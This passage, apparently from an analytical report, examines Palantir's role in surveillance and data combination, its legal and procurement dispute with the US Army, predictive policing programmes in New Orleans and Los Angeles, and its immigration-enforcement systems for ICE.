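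Thiel's argument is plausible for a single investigation. If Lena can quickly establish that Marek is the wrong man, the agency can leave him alone. But better analysis also makes a large collection more valuable, which gives agencies a reason to collect more. Gus Hunt of the CIA used this argument to justify keeping everything. GCHQ used Palantir to get more out of the data XKEYSCORE had gathered, and the published documents contain no sign that anyone gathered less as a result.

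Palantir's access controls and logs make an agency that uses them well easier to supervise than one whose staff email spreadsheets to each other. But the agency sets the permissions and decides who reads the logs. If its policy lets every analyst search every record, the software will allow those searches, and the logs will show only that staff followed the policy. The logs can also show that an analyst looked someone up, but an official still has to decide whether the analyst had a good reason.

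Palantir has also set up human checks. According to Fortune (2026), it has an internal privacy team of engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, and an ethics hotline for staff. In 2012 it created an outside privacy council, which could only advise. When The Intercept asked current and former council members about Palantir's work for spy agencies, only one gave a substantive answer. Omer Tene, a privacy scholar at Stanford, said he was unaware of the specific relationship the reporter described and was not free to say whether intelligence work had caused tension with the council. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the council ever changed a product or stopped a sale.

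On the podcast Karp said that a Democratic administration had once asked Palantir to build a database of Muslims and that the company had never done anything of the kind. If this is true, it speaks well of the company's judgement but weakens the claim about design, since Palantir would not have needed to refuse a request that its software made impossible. Alec Ross, a former State Department adviser, raised a related problem that better software would not solve. Even if people could trust Palantir to avoid dubious projects, he said, other companies would learn to build the same thing.

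### Who is responsible for the data?

Palantir says that it is "not in the business of collecting, mining, or selling data" and that customers use its software on data they already have. This distinguishes it from data brokers such as ChoicePoint. In his letter to investors, Karp contrasted Palantir with companies that collect personal data to sell advertising. Critics who say Palantir owns a giant database are wrong about how it makes money.

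The claim that Palantir is therefore not a surveillance company is weaker. In 1988 the computer scientist Roger Clarke coined the word "dataveillance" for the systematic use of personal data systems to investigate or monitor people, whoever collected the data. The law professor Daniel Solove, in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), treated combining records as a separate harm from collecting them, because facts that reveal little on their own can reveal a lot together. Marek's bank knew about his payment and the customs service knew about his timers, but only the combined records made him a suspect. Andrew Iliadis and Amelia Acker applied this kind of argument to Palantir in *The Seer and the Seen* (2022), which studied 155 of its patents and described it as a surveillance platform.

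Most people would say that a firm that makes wiretapping equipment is in the surveillance business, even though it owns none of the conversations. Palantir could reply that the agency combines the data and that a supplier of tools is not responsible for every use of them. European data protection law makes a similar distinction between the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and a company that processes the data for it, but that company also has duties, such as keeping the data secure.

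Palantir's engineers also help customers decide which databases to connect, and the company hosts some customers' data on systems it controls. Lev-Ram reported that Palantir expected clients to make the relevant data fully available to its researchers. Some customers also use records from outside their organisations. The bank Santander used the software to check its own customers against outside sources, which in such projects typically included criminal databases and social media.

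Karp has argued that elected governments, not engineers in Silicon Valley, should decide how to use such technology. The argument is serious, and many people would not want a software company to overrule a democratic government. But Palantir chooses its customers. It will not work for America's adversaries, and it turned down a tobacco company because it feared the firm would use the software to find vulnerable people and sell them cigarettes. An agency is responsible for whom it investigates and whether it has the right to hold the data, but a company that can refuse a sale on ethical grounds shares some responsibility for the sales it makes.

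An agency that keeps all its original records can still find it hard to leave Palantir, because its staff have spent years mapping fields, merging identities and building their work on the result. GCHQ's analysts warned in 2008 that adopting Palantir could leave the agency "utterly dependent on a commercial product". When New York's police department decided to replace Palantir in 2017, one attraction of the new system was that it would give the department more control, according to BuzzFeed News' *There's A Fight Brewing Between The NYPD And Silicon Valley's Palantir*.

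## Palantir and the US Army, from lawsuit to enterprise agreement

Palantir found it harder to sell to the US Army than to the CIA because the Army was already paying for its own system. The Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A) combines intelligence from sensors, intercepts and informants with maps and weather reports, so that Army units can search and share it. Palantir tried for years to sell the Army its software, then sued in 2016. In 2025 the Army signed an agreement allowing it to order up to $10 billion of Palantir's products.

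The idea for such a system came out of the fighting in Kuwait and Iraq in the early 1990s. The other services have their own versions. The Army awarded the first development contract for its own in 2001, and Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Northrop Grumman all worked on it. By 2017 it had cost nearly $6 billion, according to Brill's *Trump, Palantir, and the Battle to Clean Up a Huge Army Procurement* (2017). The system combined about a hundred commercial products with government-written and open-source software, and much of the work was getting them to run together.

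### Why units in Afghanistan asked for Palantir

A Marine captain who served in Afghanistan told Brill that he had to switch between programs in the system and could never see everything at once. If he misspelled a name, the system did not match it to other reports on the same man. Secure connections were rare, so an officer's records often stayed on his laptop and his replacement started with nothing.

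Palantir's software was designed to join records and match names. Douglas Philippone, a former Army Ranger who ran the company's military sales, failed to sell it to the Pentagon's buyers, so he went to units that had small budgets of their own. A Special Forces unit in Iraq bought the first licences in 2009, for less than $100,000 according to Philippone. By the end of 2010, more than three dozen Special Forces and Marine units had the software.

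In July 2010 Michael Flynn, the general in charge of intelligence in Afghanistan, formally asked the Pentagon to buy Palantir for the troops there. He wrote that the lack of proper tools meant "operational opportunities missed and lives lost". The Army refused, saying DCGS-A already did much of what he wanted and would soon do the rest. Brill counted 28 urgent requests over four years. An officer in the 82nd Airborne Division complained that DCGS-A had continually overpromised, whereas "Palantir actually works".

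Army officials suspected Palantir's salespeople of prompting these requests, and Brill accepts that they often did. Brill, who could not remember a more one-sided legal dispute, is a friend of David Boies, whose law firm represented Palantir. But the salespeople would have struggled to prompt 28 complaints about a system that worked well.

Army units and headquarters also needed different things. A unit on a short tour wanted software that worked on its own laptops that week, while headquarters had to keep one system running across the whole force, and exchanging data with the other services, long after the tour ended.

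### What the tests measured

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, judges whether new systems work in realistic conditions. It calls a system effective if troops can do their job with it, suitable if it is reliable and usable enough, and survivable if it can withstand attack, including hacking. DOT&E reported in *Distributed Common Ground System* that DCGS-A had failed on all three counts in a test in May and June 2012. It said an earlier trial, in 2011, had not reproduced field conditions.

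The head of the Army's own test command told the Army's chief of staff that servers had failed every 5.5 hours of the test and top-secret workstations every 10.8 hours of use, according to Defense One's *Distributed common ground system comes under fire* (2012). Operators also needed several screens open to complete one task, which sometimes froze the workstation.

The system that Palantir wanted to replace in 2016 was better than the one that had failed in 2012. After that failure, the Army removed the top-secret part and fixed the most serious security faults. A later version did better at Fort Bliss, Texas, in May 2015. DOT&E found it effective, though users rated its usability low and those with heavy workloads had to restart it about every 20 hours. By 2016 DOT&E also considered it suitable, provided the Army trained its users intensively, and noted that it could draw on more than 700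 intelligence sources. It was still not survivable because of faults in the Army's network, which a replacement would probably have had to use too.

The Army assessed Palantir much less thoroughly. According to Marian Blank Horn, the judge who later heard Palantir's lawsuit, an Army official cancelled a planned laboratory evaluation in February 2009 and advised the company to work with Northrop Grumman instead (Horn, 2016, *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*). A second evaluation, planned for late 2010, did not go ahead either.

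In March 2012 the Army's test command surveyed 57 people who used Palantir and 43 supervisors. Brill reports that 96 per cent of users called it effective and easy to use. The report, which a general signed on 25 April, recommended more servers and more training, and quoted a user who thought Palantir "far superior to the DCGS suite". But the survey collected opinions from people already using the software. It did not produce failure rates like those for DCGS-A, or test the two systems on the same task. Some users also said they could not connect to servers on other bases, so Palantir had connection problems too.

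Within weeks the head of the test command withdrew the report, had copies destroyed and issued a revised version. Brill describes this as a cover-up. William Grisoli, the general who investigated it for the Army, concluded that the original recommendations had gone beyond what such a report should contain and that nobody had applied improper pressure. But he found that the decision followed a conversation with Mary Legere, the Army's head of intelligence, who had objected to adding 40 hours of Palantir training to the Army intelligence school's course. He also wrote that some intelligence staff had at times "lost some of their objectivity" about Palantir. Grisoli was investigating his own service, but he interviewed the people involved soon after the events, and Horn saw no reason to set his findings aside.

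According to Brill, the research organisation MITRE drafted a mostly favourable evaluation of Palantir in 2013, but the study ended without a final report. The Army therefore began planning the next version of DCGS-A without having published a side-by-side test of the two systems. Legere later testified that "both sides misrepresent the capabilities of both".

### The commercial preference and the Army's plan

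Palantir's lawsuit rested on the commercial preference, the rule in the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 that favours existing commercial products. The Federal Circuit's appeal decision, *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018), sets out the rule as it then stood. The rule required agencies, "to the maximum extent practicable", to describe their needs in terms of functions, performance or essential physical characteristics, to define those needs so that commercial products could meet them, and to let sellers of such products compete.

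Before inviting bids, the agency had to research the market and use the results to determine whether there were commercial products that:

- met its requirements;
- could meet them if someone modified the product; or
- could meet them if the agency modified its requirements "to a reasonable extent".

The last of these was the most demanding. Before rejecting a product over one unusual requirement, an agency had to ask whether it could reasonably change that requirement. A product still counted as commercial if it needed only minor changes for the government, and both sides in the lawsuit agreed that Palantir's Gotham was a commercial product.

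The Army had received repeated advice to buy at least part of the new system. In July 2014 MITRE recommended starting with a commercial cloud service and a ready-made data platform, then adding other applications. An Army paper of January 2015 named Palantir and IBM as possible suppliers of such a platform. In July 2015 Army analysts also preferred a mix of commercial and purpose-built software.

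That same month, however, the Army's official market research report concluded that "the development effort cannot be procured as a commercial product". The report listed three features that it said companies did not sell, including "data fusion" (combining information from different sources), but gave no analysis to support this. It also marked Palantir's answers as non-responsive because the company had not described any relevant development work. Palantir had been trying to argue that the Army did not need to develop the platform at all.

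The Army's reasoning was close to circular. Once the Army had defined its need as a development project, no existing product could satisfy it, because companies don't sell development as a finished product.

In December 2015 the Army invited bids for a six-year contract valued at $206 million (Wilson, 2016, *Palantir Wins Challenge To $206M Army Deal*). Under this cost-plus contract, one contractor would design the new system, choose its components and make them work together. Palantir sold its software at a fixed price and lacked the cost-accounting system bidders needed.

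### What the courts required

Palantir protested first to GAO, which rejected the protest in *Palantir USG, Inc* (2016). GAO thought it reasonable for the Army to want a single contractor responsible for the whole system. If the Army bought a platform itself and gave it to another company to integrate, it would bear the risk that the parts did not work together. An Army contracting official added that the government needed the code it had paid for so it could maintain the system later. Palantir had not claimed that its product could do everything the Army wanted.

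On 30 June 2016 Palantir sued in the Court of Federal Claims. The next day, six months after inviting bids, the Army formally determined that no commercial product or combination of products would meet its needs. Horn ruled for Palantir that October. She found that the Army had known of a realistic commercial alternative but had not properly considered it, and she barred it from awarding the contract until it had "properly and sincerely complied" with the law.

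Horn did not order the Army to buy Palantir's software or decide that the software was good enough, and she let the Army choose how to do its research. Palantir had accused officials of a long-standing bias against it, citing the cancelled evaluations and some hostile emails. She accepted that relations had been strained but found no clear and convincing evidence of bias or bad faith.

Palantir also had to show that the Army's mistake had deprived it of a real chance to compete. One of its engineers reviewed 898 requirements for the new system and said that Palantir's software met 581 as sold, could meet another 242 after routine set-up, and needed new add-ons for the other 75. The Army's expert replied that there was too little information to show that the software met them all. Horn concluded only that Palantir might have been able to meet some or all of the Army's needs.

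The government appealed, arguing that Horn had added to the law by requiring the Army to "fully investigate" commercial products. The Federal Circuit upheld her ruling in September 2018. It treated her phrase as equivalent to "determine", the word used in the law. It agreed that agencies did not have to write down their determination, but said the record must allow judges to see that the agency had made one rationally. The Army's few lines were not enough, especially since it had called fusion, among other features, unavailable, while its own files described Gotham as a "fusion and analysis platform".

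GAO and the courts reached opposite results partly because they focused on different questions. GAO considered whether the Army's plan was reasonable, while the courts considered whether the Army had done the research that the law required before it chose any plan. An agency that does this research properly can still decide to pay for development.

Procurement lawyers disagreed about how much the ruling had changed. In *Commercial Products and Services*, Schooner asked whether it had raised the standard for market research or was "much ado about nothing", though he thought it seemed to make an existing duty more urgent. At the least, the ruling gave companies a stronger way to make agencies explain themselves.

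Palantir has since made the same argument against another part of the Pentagon. In May 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company had filed a protest against the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had spent eight years developing a database system called MARS. Palantir said the agency was wasting money by building from scratch, and the agency answered that MARS already used mostly commercial software. The Army could have said the same of DCGS-A, which included about a hundred commercial products. In both cases, the dispute is really over who supplies the central platform that connects the other software.

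### The competition with Raytheon

The Army changed course before the appeal was over. In March 2018 it chose Palantir and Raytheon, one of the companies behind the original DCGS-A, to compete to supply a new version for troops in the field. The contract was worth up to $876 million. Soldiers tried both companies' products, and in March 2019 the Army picked Palantir's.

The lawsuit had given Palantir another chance to compete, but the company still had to beat a rival in a trial with the people who would use the software. The dispute may not have delayed the Army much, because on the schedule in DOT&E's 2016 assessment, its next version of DCGS-A would not have reached its main operational test until fiscal year 2019.

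### From 75 contracts to one

The Army later used Palantir's software for much more than intelligence. Its Vantage system, which runs on that software, combines data on recruiting, supplies, finance and whether units are ready to fight. In December 2024 Palantir announced a follow-on contract for Vantage worth $400.7 million over up to four years, with a ceiling of $618.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Extends Army Vantage Deal With $618.9 Million Contract* (2024).

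By the following summer the Army was buying from Palantir through 75 separate contracts, made up of 15 prime contracts and 60 related ones. On 31 July 2025 it replaced them all with an enterprise agreement, a single framework contract through which the Army and other parts of the Pentagon can order the company's commercial products for up to ten years. The agreement caps spending at $10 billion, but the U.S. Army (2025) stressed that it does not commit the Army to spending any particular amount.

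Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) pointed out that the agreement came four months after the Army abruptly cancelled plans for a separate contract for modern software development, also worth $10 billion. Other companies could have bid for that contract, but the agreement covers only Palantir's products.

Palantir also does well under commercial solutions openings, a simpler procedure for buying innovative products. The Pentagon introduced them partly to attract newcomers. In fiscal year 2025 Palantir received 40 per cent of the unclassified money committed this way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). Its share was only $27 million, of which $19.6 million came from a single award.

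Palantir has won some of its newer Army work through open competition. In September 2026 the Army gave it a $48.1 million contract for software to track ammunition from production to use, replacing nine older systems. According to *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (Terrill, 2026), the company won a three-stage, six-week contest. It has 12 months to develop the software and will then support it for five years. The DCGS-A contract that Palantir challenged in 2016 allowed six years for development and related work.

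### The "Funding Palantir" memo

On 4 August 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, issued a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir". He told the Pentagon's acquisition and finance chiefs to "fund up to $243.9M for Palantir services" until the end of March 2027, and to work with the armed forces to find money for the period to December 2028. Feinberg's reason was that the company was helping the Pentagon and its main contractors understand delays in producing and maintaining critical munitions. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026) noted that he did not specify the products or the source of the money.

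Wakeman (2026) points out in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* that Feinberg also gave no legal grounds for skipping a competition. The usual grounds are urgency, only one capable supplier, essential follow-on work and national security, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition*. Any of these might apply here, but officials normally have to document which.

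A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the memo was "standard practice" and that the department issued similar ones for many companies, but declined to name another company that had received one. A better defence would be that the memo is an instruction to find money, not a contract. If officials spend the money through an existing contract, such as the Army's enterprise agreement, they may not need a new justification for each order. But Feinberg named no such contract, so outsiders cannot check whether this applies. Rivals that sell software for tracking production had no chance to offer it, because the memo named a supplier instead of stating a requirement.

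### The case for one supplier and the risk of lock-in

The Army expects the enterprise agreement to save money. Large orders bring discounts, and buying directly from Palantir removes the fees that resellers and other contractors used to add. The Army did not publish the size of either saving. It also expects to get software to soldiers faster, because a unit can place an order without negotiating a new contract.

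Shared data may be the stronger argument. An Army journal article that Terrill cited described how the old ammunition systems ran separately, so a commander could change a training schedule without changing the forecast of ammunition needed for it. If both sets of records are in one shared model, the forecast can change with the schedule. Splitting this work among several suppliers could bring back the problem of connecting their systems, which GAO thought the Army could reasonably want to avoid in 2016.

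The main argument against relying on one supplier is vendor lock-in, which means that the more an organisation builds on a product, the more it costs to leave. Suppose that moving an Army command to a rival's software, including its data links, applications and training, would cost $30 million, and that the rival charges $5 million a year less than Palantir. The move would take six years to pay for itself, so an official planning five years ahead would stay. Palantir could charge up to $6 million a year more than the rival over those five years before leaving became cheaper. A discount agreed at the start does not stop Palantir from using this advantage when the contract comes up for renewal.

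Reliance on one shared system can also make security faults more serious. In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer warned in an internal memo that a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control was "very high risk". The defence company Anduril was building this network with Palantir and others to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The Army could not control who saw what on the prototype, see what users were doing or confirm that the software was secure. Palantir had long advertised access controls and audit logs as strengths of its own products.

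After the memo became public in October, Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, and Anduril said the memo described an outdated version of the prototype. The Army's chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said the review had helped the Army find and deal with the problems. These replies are plausible, because finding faults is one purpose of a prototype and other companies' applications ran on the same network. But good access controls in one company's product do not protect data that users can reach elsewhere on the network.

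Defenders of the enterprise agreement can point out that the old approach locked the Army in too. The Army spent 16 years and nearly $6 billion on DCGS-A, and kept it even after it failed its tests in 2012. The Army is also free to stop ordering from Palantir, but to do so it would need another product ready to take over and its data in a form that product could read. In 2016 the Army's contracting official wanted the code, so that the government could maintain the system without the company that built it. A customer that licenses a commercial product does not normally get that right, and the Army did not mention any terms for leaving when it announced the 2025 agreement.

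## Palantir in policing and immigration enforcement

While Palantir was trying to win over the Army, it was also selling police forces and immigration officers in the US software developed for spies and soldiers. *Big Data Surveillance*, by the sociologist Sarah Brayne (2017), describes how such sales could begin. At surveillance industry conferences, sales representatives showed police officers how another customer, usually the military, used the software and asked whether they would like something similar. Brayne had expected officers to explain a problem and ask which product would solve it, but she saw this less often.

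### Free software for New Orleans

In February 2012 Mitch Landrieu, the mayor of New Orleans, signed an agreement that gave the city Palantir's software for free. The Democratic strategist James Carville, a paid adviser to Palantir, had brought Alex Karp to meet Landrieu. According to Type Investigations (2018), whose findings The Verge published, the arrangement escaped notice because Palantir offered it as charity. The city held no competition, the council had no spending to approve, and six years later the council's president said he had never heard of the agreement.

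The New Orleans predictive policing program wasn't strictly a secret. Jay Stanley, who works on privacy at the American Civil Liberties Union, recalled in *New Orleans Program Offers Lessons In Pitfalls Of Predictive Policing* (2018) that he had heard a talk about it at a big data conference. But he thought busy council members could not be expected to learn of it that way.

The software connected police records on gangs, ballistics, probation, emergency calls and jail telephone calls. It also used field interview cards, which officers filled in when they stopped or spoke to someone, even if they made no arrest. The police chief, Ronal Serpas, had made the number of cards a measure of officers' performance, and officers completed more than 70,000 in 2011 and 2012. The city also let Palantir use its account with Accurint, a public records database that LexisNexis acquired when it bought Seisint,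 the company behind MATRIX.

After a shooting, an analyst searched these records for people connected to the victim. This was link analysis, but the police used it to estimate who might shoot someone or be shot next. Jeff Asher, a former CIA analyst who ran the work, applied the method to every shooting from 2011 to 2013 and produced a list of about 3,900 people. At a Palantir conference in 2014, he said it could identify 30 to 40 per cent of shooting victims.

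If that is right, the list was much better than chance, because it covered only about 1 per cent of the city's population. But most people on it would still not have been shot. If 400 people were shot in a year and the list included 35 per cent of them, or 140, the other 3,760 people on it (96 per cent) would not have been victims that year. The list would also have looked more accurate than it was if Asher tested it on the shootings he had used to compile it rather than on later ones.

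The police used the list to choose people for a programme called CeaseFire. Officials summoned people on probation or parole to a meeting, warned them that prosecutors would pursue any new offence as hard as they could, and offered them help with training and jobs. Of the 308 people who attended between October 2012 and March 2017, 32 found work through the programme at some point, seven completed vocational training, and 50 were detained by police after their meetings. Prosecutions moved faster, with 83 alleged gang members indicted in the programme's first 16 months.

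Murders fell during the first two years, and Carville credited the software with cutting the murder rate by about a third. Nicholas Corsaro, a criminologist who evaluated CeaseFire, found that the city's overall fall in homicides coincided with the programme. But the neighbourhoods it targeted had no statistically significant decline from the date it began, so the evaluation doesn't support the claim that the programme caused the fall. Corsaro had helped design the gang database that fed the software and didn't know the police were using the database this way.

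Palantir and the police disputed parts of the investigation. Courtney Bowman, a civil liberties engineer at Palantir, told Stanley that the company had used no machine learning or opaque algorithms, and that analysts had looked at social media only case by case. A 2016 email supports the first claim. When a police analyst asked for numerical risk scores, Bowman objected that they would give a false impression of certainty and replace human judgement. Yet the police admitted keeping a "risk assessment database" of people likely to shoot or be shot. How officers used such a list might matter more to the people on it than whether a person or an algorithm had compiled it.

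The secrecy also affected trials. Several defence lawyers said they had never seen Palantir's analysis among the evidence prosecutors gave them, although prosecutors would normally have to disclose it if the police had used it in a case. Two weeks after the investigation was published, Landrieu's office said it would not renew the agreement because the police no longer used the technology day to day. Palantir had already tried to turn the free project into paid work by offering Chicago a similar package for $3 million. It cited "proven outcomes" in New Orleans, but Chicago did not buy the package.

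### What Brayne saw in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles police began using Palantir in 2011. Brayne studied the department for two and a half years. She interviewed and observed 75 people, returning to 31 of them, rode in patrol cars and a helicopter, and watched analysts answer detectives' requests. Some divisions adopted the tools during her fieldwork, so she could see how their work changed. Her study is good evidence of how the police used the software, but she did not design it to measure whether crime fell.

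Brayne found five changes. She thought risk scores and crime forecasts mostly continued older policing in numerical form. Automatic alerts changed the work more. Officers used to search for a name when they had a reason to, but now they could ask Palantir to notify them whenever a particular person, car or address appeared in a new record.

The two largest changes concerned whose data the police held. A network diagram of one suspect might include his sister, girlfriend and colleagues, and anyone listed on his car's registration. Police and Palantir staff often told Brayne that only people who had been in contact with the criminal justice system were "in the system", but a link to someone who had was enough to include these relatives and colleagues. Cameras that read number plates also recorded every passing car.

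The police were also adding records that other organisations had collected for their own purposes, such as foreclosures, road tolls and utility bills. Staff said they were working on adding customers' addresses and telephone numbers from pizza chains. One civilian employee doubted that anyone had thought this through. The employee called it wishful thinking to keep collecting data in the hope that "something good will just happen".

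Some of the data tools clearly helped the police. In one case, after someone left a body in a remote spot, the police checked a nearby plate reader and found three cars that had passed at the right time. They focused on the one from Compton and learned that its owner belonged to a gang at war with the victim's. This got them a search warrant, which led to an arrest. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, Brayne later described several of the tools in her book as "plainly useful".

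The software also produced new data about people under suspicion. One detective told Brayne that a national database showed him how often other officers had searched for a name. He took a high number as grounds for suspicion: "Just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught." Supervisors can also use these search records to catch officers who misuse data.

### How a list can feed on its own stops

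Brayne's best-known example is Operation LASER, a federally funded programme that began in one division in 2011 and reached 16 of the city's 21 police areas by 2018. One part concentrated patrols in places with a lot of gun crime, and the other ranked people. Analysts gave someone five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a previous arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record, plus one point for each contact with the police. Each area was supposed to keep a list of the 12 people with the most points, called "chronic offenders". Analysts used Palantir to check their histories and produce a bulletin on each for patrol officers.

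Suppose that two invented men, Dean and Joel, have the same history, except that an officer once stopped Dean for jaywalking:

| | Dean | Joel |
|---|---|---|
| Gang membership, probation and a handgun arrest | 15 | 15 |
| Earlier stops | 1 | 0 |
| Score when the police draw up the list | 16 | 15 |
| Stops over the next six months | 12 | 0 |
| Score after six months | 28 | 15 |

Dean takes the last place on the list and Joel just misses it. Patrol officers now recognise Dean from his bulletin and stop him about twice a month. After six months his score is nearly double Joel's, though neither man has committed a crime. An analyst who sees only the scores will conclude that Dean is much more dangerous. If both men carry drugs, the police are more likely to catch Dean, and his arrest will seem to confirm the list was right.

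One officer told Brayne that a man might be stopped one day for jaywalking and the next for failing to signal, "so that's two points". Another told her that the division had adopted points partly to comply with federal rules on targeting individuals, and to avoid appearing to keep a database of gang members.

The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General later checked how the programme worked in practice. Its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) suggests that the feedback was weaker than Brayne's account implies, at least for most people on the lists. The department's documents allowed a point only for a "quality" contact in the past two years. They didn't define the term, but staff explained that it meant an incident involving a gun. Under that rule, stops for jaywalking would have added nothing to Dean's score. Most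 people for whom the database gave a breakdown had fewer than five such contacts, though several had between 20 and 45.

Officers often could not find the people on the lists. Their attempts to make contact or check on someone's parole failed about 70 per cent of the time, and almost 30 per cent of the people in the database had no follow-up recorded. But the database dated only from 2017 and lacked some earlier records, while Brayne had watched one division in the programme's early years. Both accounts could therefore be accurate if a feedback loop affected a small number of people whom officers stopped repeatedly.

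The Office of the Inspector General found the more basic problem that many areas were not following the points system. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had no points. Five of the eight areas the office visited chose people on the informal recommendation of officers, and two of those areas ignored points altogether. Among people with a detailed score, 44 per cent had no more than one arrest for a violent crime. One area used its bulletins to tell officers to stop the person named or to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so", though the city's lawyers had approved a warning that a bulletin alone could not justify a stop.

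About 31 per cent of those on the active lists were Black and 53 per cent Hispanic, close to the proportions among people arrested for violent crime. This suggests the lists did not make the disparity in arrests much worse, but the comparison cannot show that the arrests were fair, and the points were based partly on arrests.

Justice & Security Strategies, the research company that helped create LASER, thought the programme had worked very well. It reported that homicides in the first area fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. But it was evaluating its own programme, for which it received about $413,000, and homicides in a single area can vary a lot from year to year. Between 2017 and 2018, violent crime fell by 5 per cent in the zones LASER targeted and by 4 per cent outside them. About half the police time recorded in those zones came from empty parked cars, some of them at police stations.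 The inspector general's staff warned against drawing strong conclusions from such figures.

The LAPD stopped using the lists in August 2018 and said in April 2019 that it would end them, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*. It could drop the lists without giving up Palantir because the points were the department's own policy, and another force could create a similar list with a spreadsheet.

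### FALCON and Investigative Case Management

Palantir's largest domestic law-enforcement work is for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). ICE has two main branches. Homeland Security Investigations pursues crimes such as smuggling and human trafficking, while Enforcement and Removal Operations arrests and deports people in the country unlawfully. Palantir's early systems were mainly for the investigators. By September 2025, ICE had spent more than $200 million on Palantir contracts, according to Techdirt's *How Palantir Is Mapping Everyone’s Data For The Government* (2025).

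Two laws require agencies to disclose some information about such systems. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires them to publish a notice describing each system of records and how they may use the records, though the act protects only citizens and permanent residents. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires a privacy assessment for new systems that hold personal information.

FALCON, the first of ICE's Palantir systems, lets agents search and analyse records to decide whom to investigate and to find connections between suspects. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the FALCON Search & Analysis System* (2012) gives ICE's existing authority to investigate violations of criminal, civil and administrative law as the legal basis for the system.

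FALCON takes regular copies of other government databases, mostly from DHS, and agents can upload any data relevant to an investigation, according to the records notice that DHS published in 2017. It collects nothing directly from the public. The department lists the regular sources in its privacy assessment, but it cannot list in advance everything agents will upload. Documents obtained by the campaign group Just Futures Law show that FALCON also searches commercial data and connects with tools for extracting data from phones, as Biometric Update reported. The documents also raised concerns that investigators were using student visa records in criminal cases.

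ICE agents use Investigative Case Management (ICM) to record and manage their cases. It helps them build a case and decide what to do next, such as seeking a prosecution. ICE hired Palantir to build the system in 2014 for more than $41 million, according to EPIC, which sued for documents about the company's work. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for ICE Investigative Case Management* (2016) presented ICM as a replacement for part of an older database of customs and border records. ICM therefore continued work that ICE was already doing, under the same investigative powers.

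ICM also made ICE depend on Palantir. In 2019 the agency planned to give the company another order, worth $49.9 million, to maintain and improve the system. ICE (2019) justified limiting competition for the order by saying that ICM was built from a commercial product and needed continued support. In June 2026 ICE paid Palantir about $45.8 million more to modernise the system.

### From investigations to deportations

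In April 2025 ICE added a system called ImmigrationOS to its case-management contract with Palantir for about $30 million. The system was meant to help officials choose whom to arrest first, record who had left the country voluntarily and follow each case from identification to removal. ICE said the work was needed to carry out President Trump's orders on immigration enforcement. It did not hold a competition, arguing that the need was urgent and that only Palantir could deliver in time. Palantir probably was the quickest option, partly because ICE had spent the previous decade building its records on the company's software.

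ImmigrationOS was for managing deportations, whereas ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting) helps officers find people to deport. The Palantir app appeared on their phones during a large operation in Minneapolis in the winter of 2025–26. It combines data from government agencies and other sources into a profile of each person, puts people on lists and shows their locations on a map. It also gives a "confidence score" for the accuracy of the information, according to *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026).

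The score is useful only if officers know how often it is right. If addresses with a score of 90 are correct nine times out of ten, officers who visit 100 of them will go to about ten wrong homes, and some of the people they meet there may be citizens. An old address in a data broker's records could cause this error. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reported in August 2026 that ICE wanted to add LexisNexis's records to a Palantir system.

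Loftus reported that ICE had not published a privacy assessment of ELITE. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior official at DHS, said the app had not gone through the usual process for preventing abuse. ICE had hired more than 12,000 people quickly, and thousands started work before their background checks were complete. A deportation officer said new recruits could use ELITE without full clearance, and five officials in different regions said colleagues with incomplete checks were still working at ICE. DHS and Palantir did not respond to Loftus.

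Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is an important source of ELITE's data. It holds the addresses of millions of patients and pays for some emergency treatment of immigrants without legal status. More than 20 states sued to stop it from giving data to ICE. In court, the government relied on an immigration law that requires federal agencies to share what they know about the identity and location of non-citizens. In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria let ICE have basic details, such as addresses and dates of birth, of people from those states who were in the country unlawfully.

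### Moving visa screening to Palantir

In October 2026 ICE extended its use of Palantir to the system that tracks visa screening. The system holds case records from checks on visa applicants by ICE, the State Department and the border agency, and helps officials decide whether an applicant is a security risk before they get a visa. Kimery (2026), in *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry*, reported that ICE had cancelled a planned competition for the contract to support the system and would move it to Foundry.

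ICE had expected the five-year support contract to cost between $5 million and $10 million. According to *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026), the agency's five-page justification gave no price or timetable for the move and did not explain why it had chosen Palantir. Wakeman noted that the Pentagon's "Funding Palantir" memo two months earlier had also left out the legal grounds for avoiding a competition. The visa document included one award, of $1.65 million, to the existing contractor, Steampunk, to keep the old system running for up to two years. ICE was still looking into which contractors could carry out the move.

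ICE had good reason to prefer Foundry, which its staff already used. Homeland Security Investigations had spent more than $150 million on its own analysis platform, RAVEn, but in August 2026 the DHS inspector general reported that agents in six of the 11 field offices it examined had largely stopped using RAVEn. But that failure doesn't explain why ICE could not compare Foundry with other commercial products.

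Moving the records will not correct them. In 2022 DHS auditors found that 13 of the 120 visa files they sampled had too little evidence to support the analysts' conclusions, and that failed data transfers had left some notes incomplete. All three of the auditors' recommendations were still open in October 2026. Tang pointed out that ICE did not mention checking the data after the move in its justification. If nobody checks, an incomplete file could look more reliable in the new system than in the old one.

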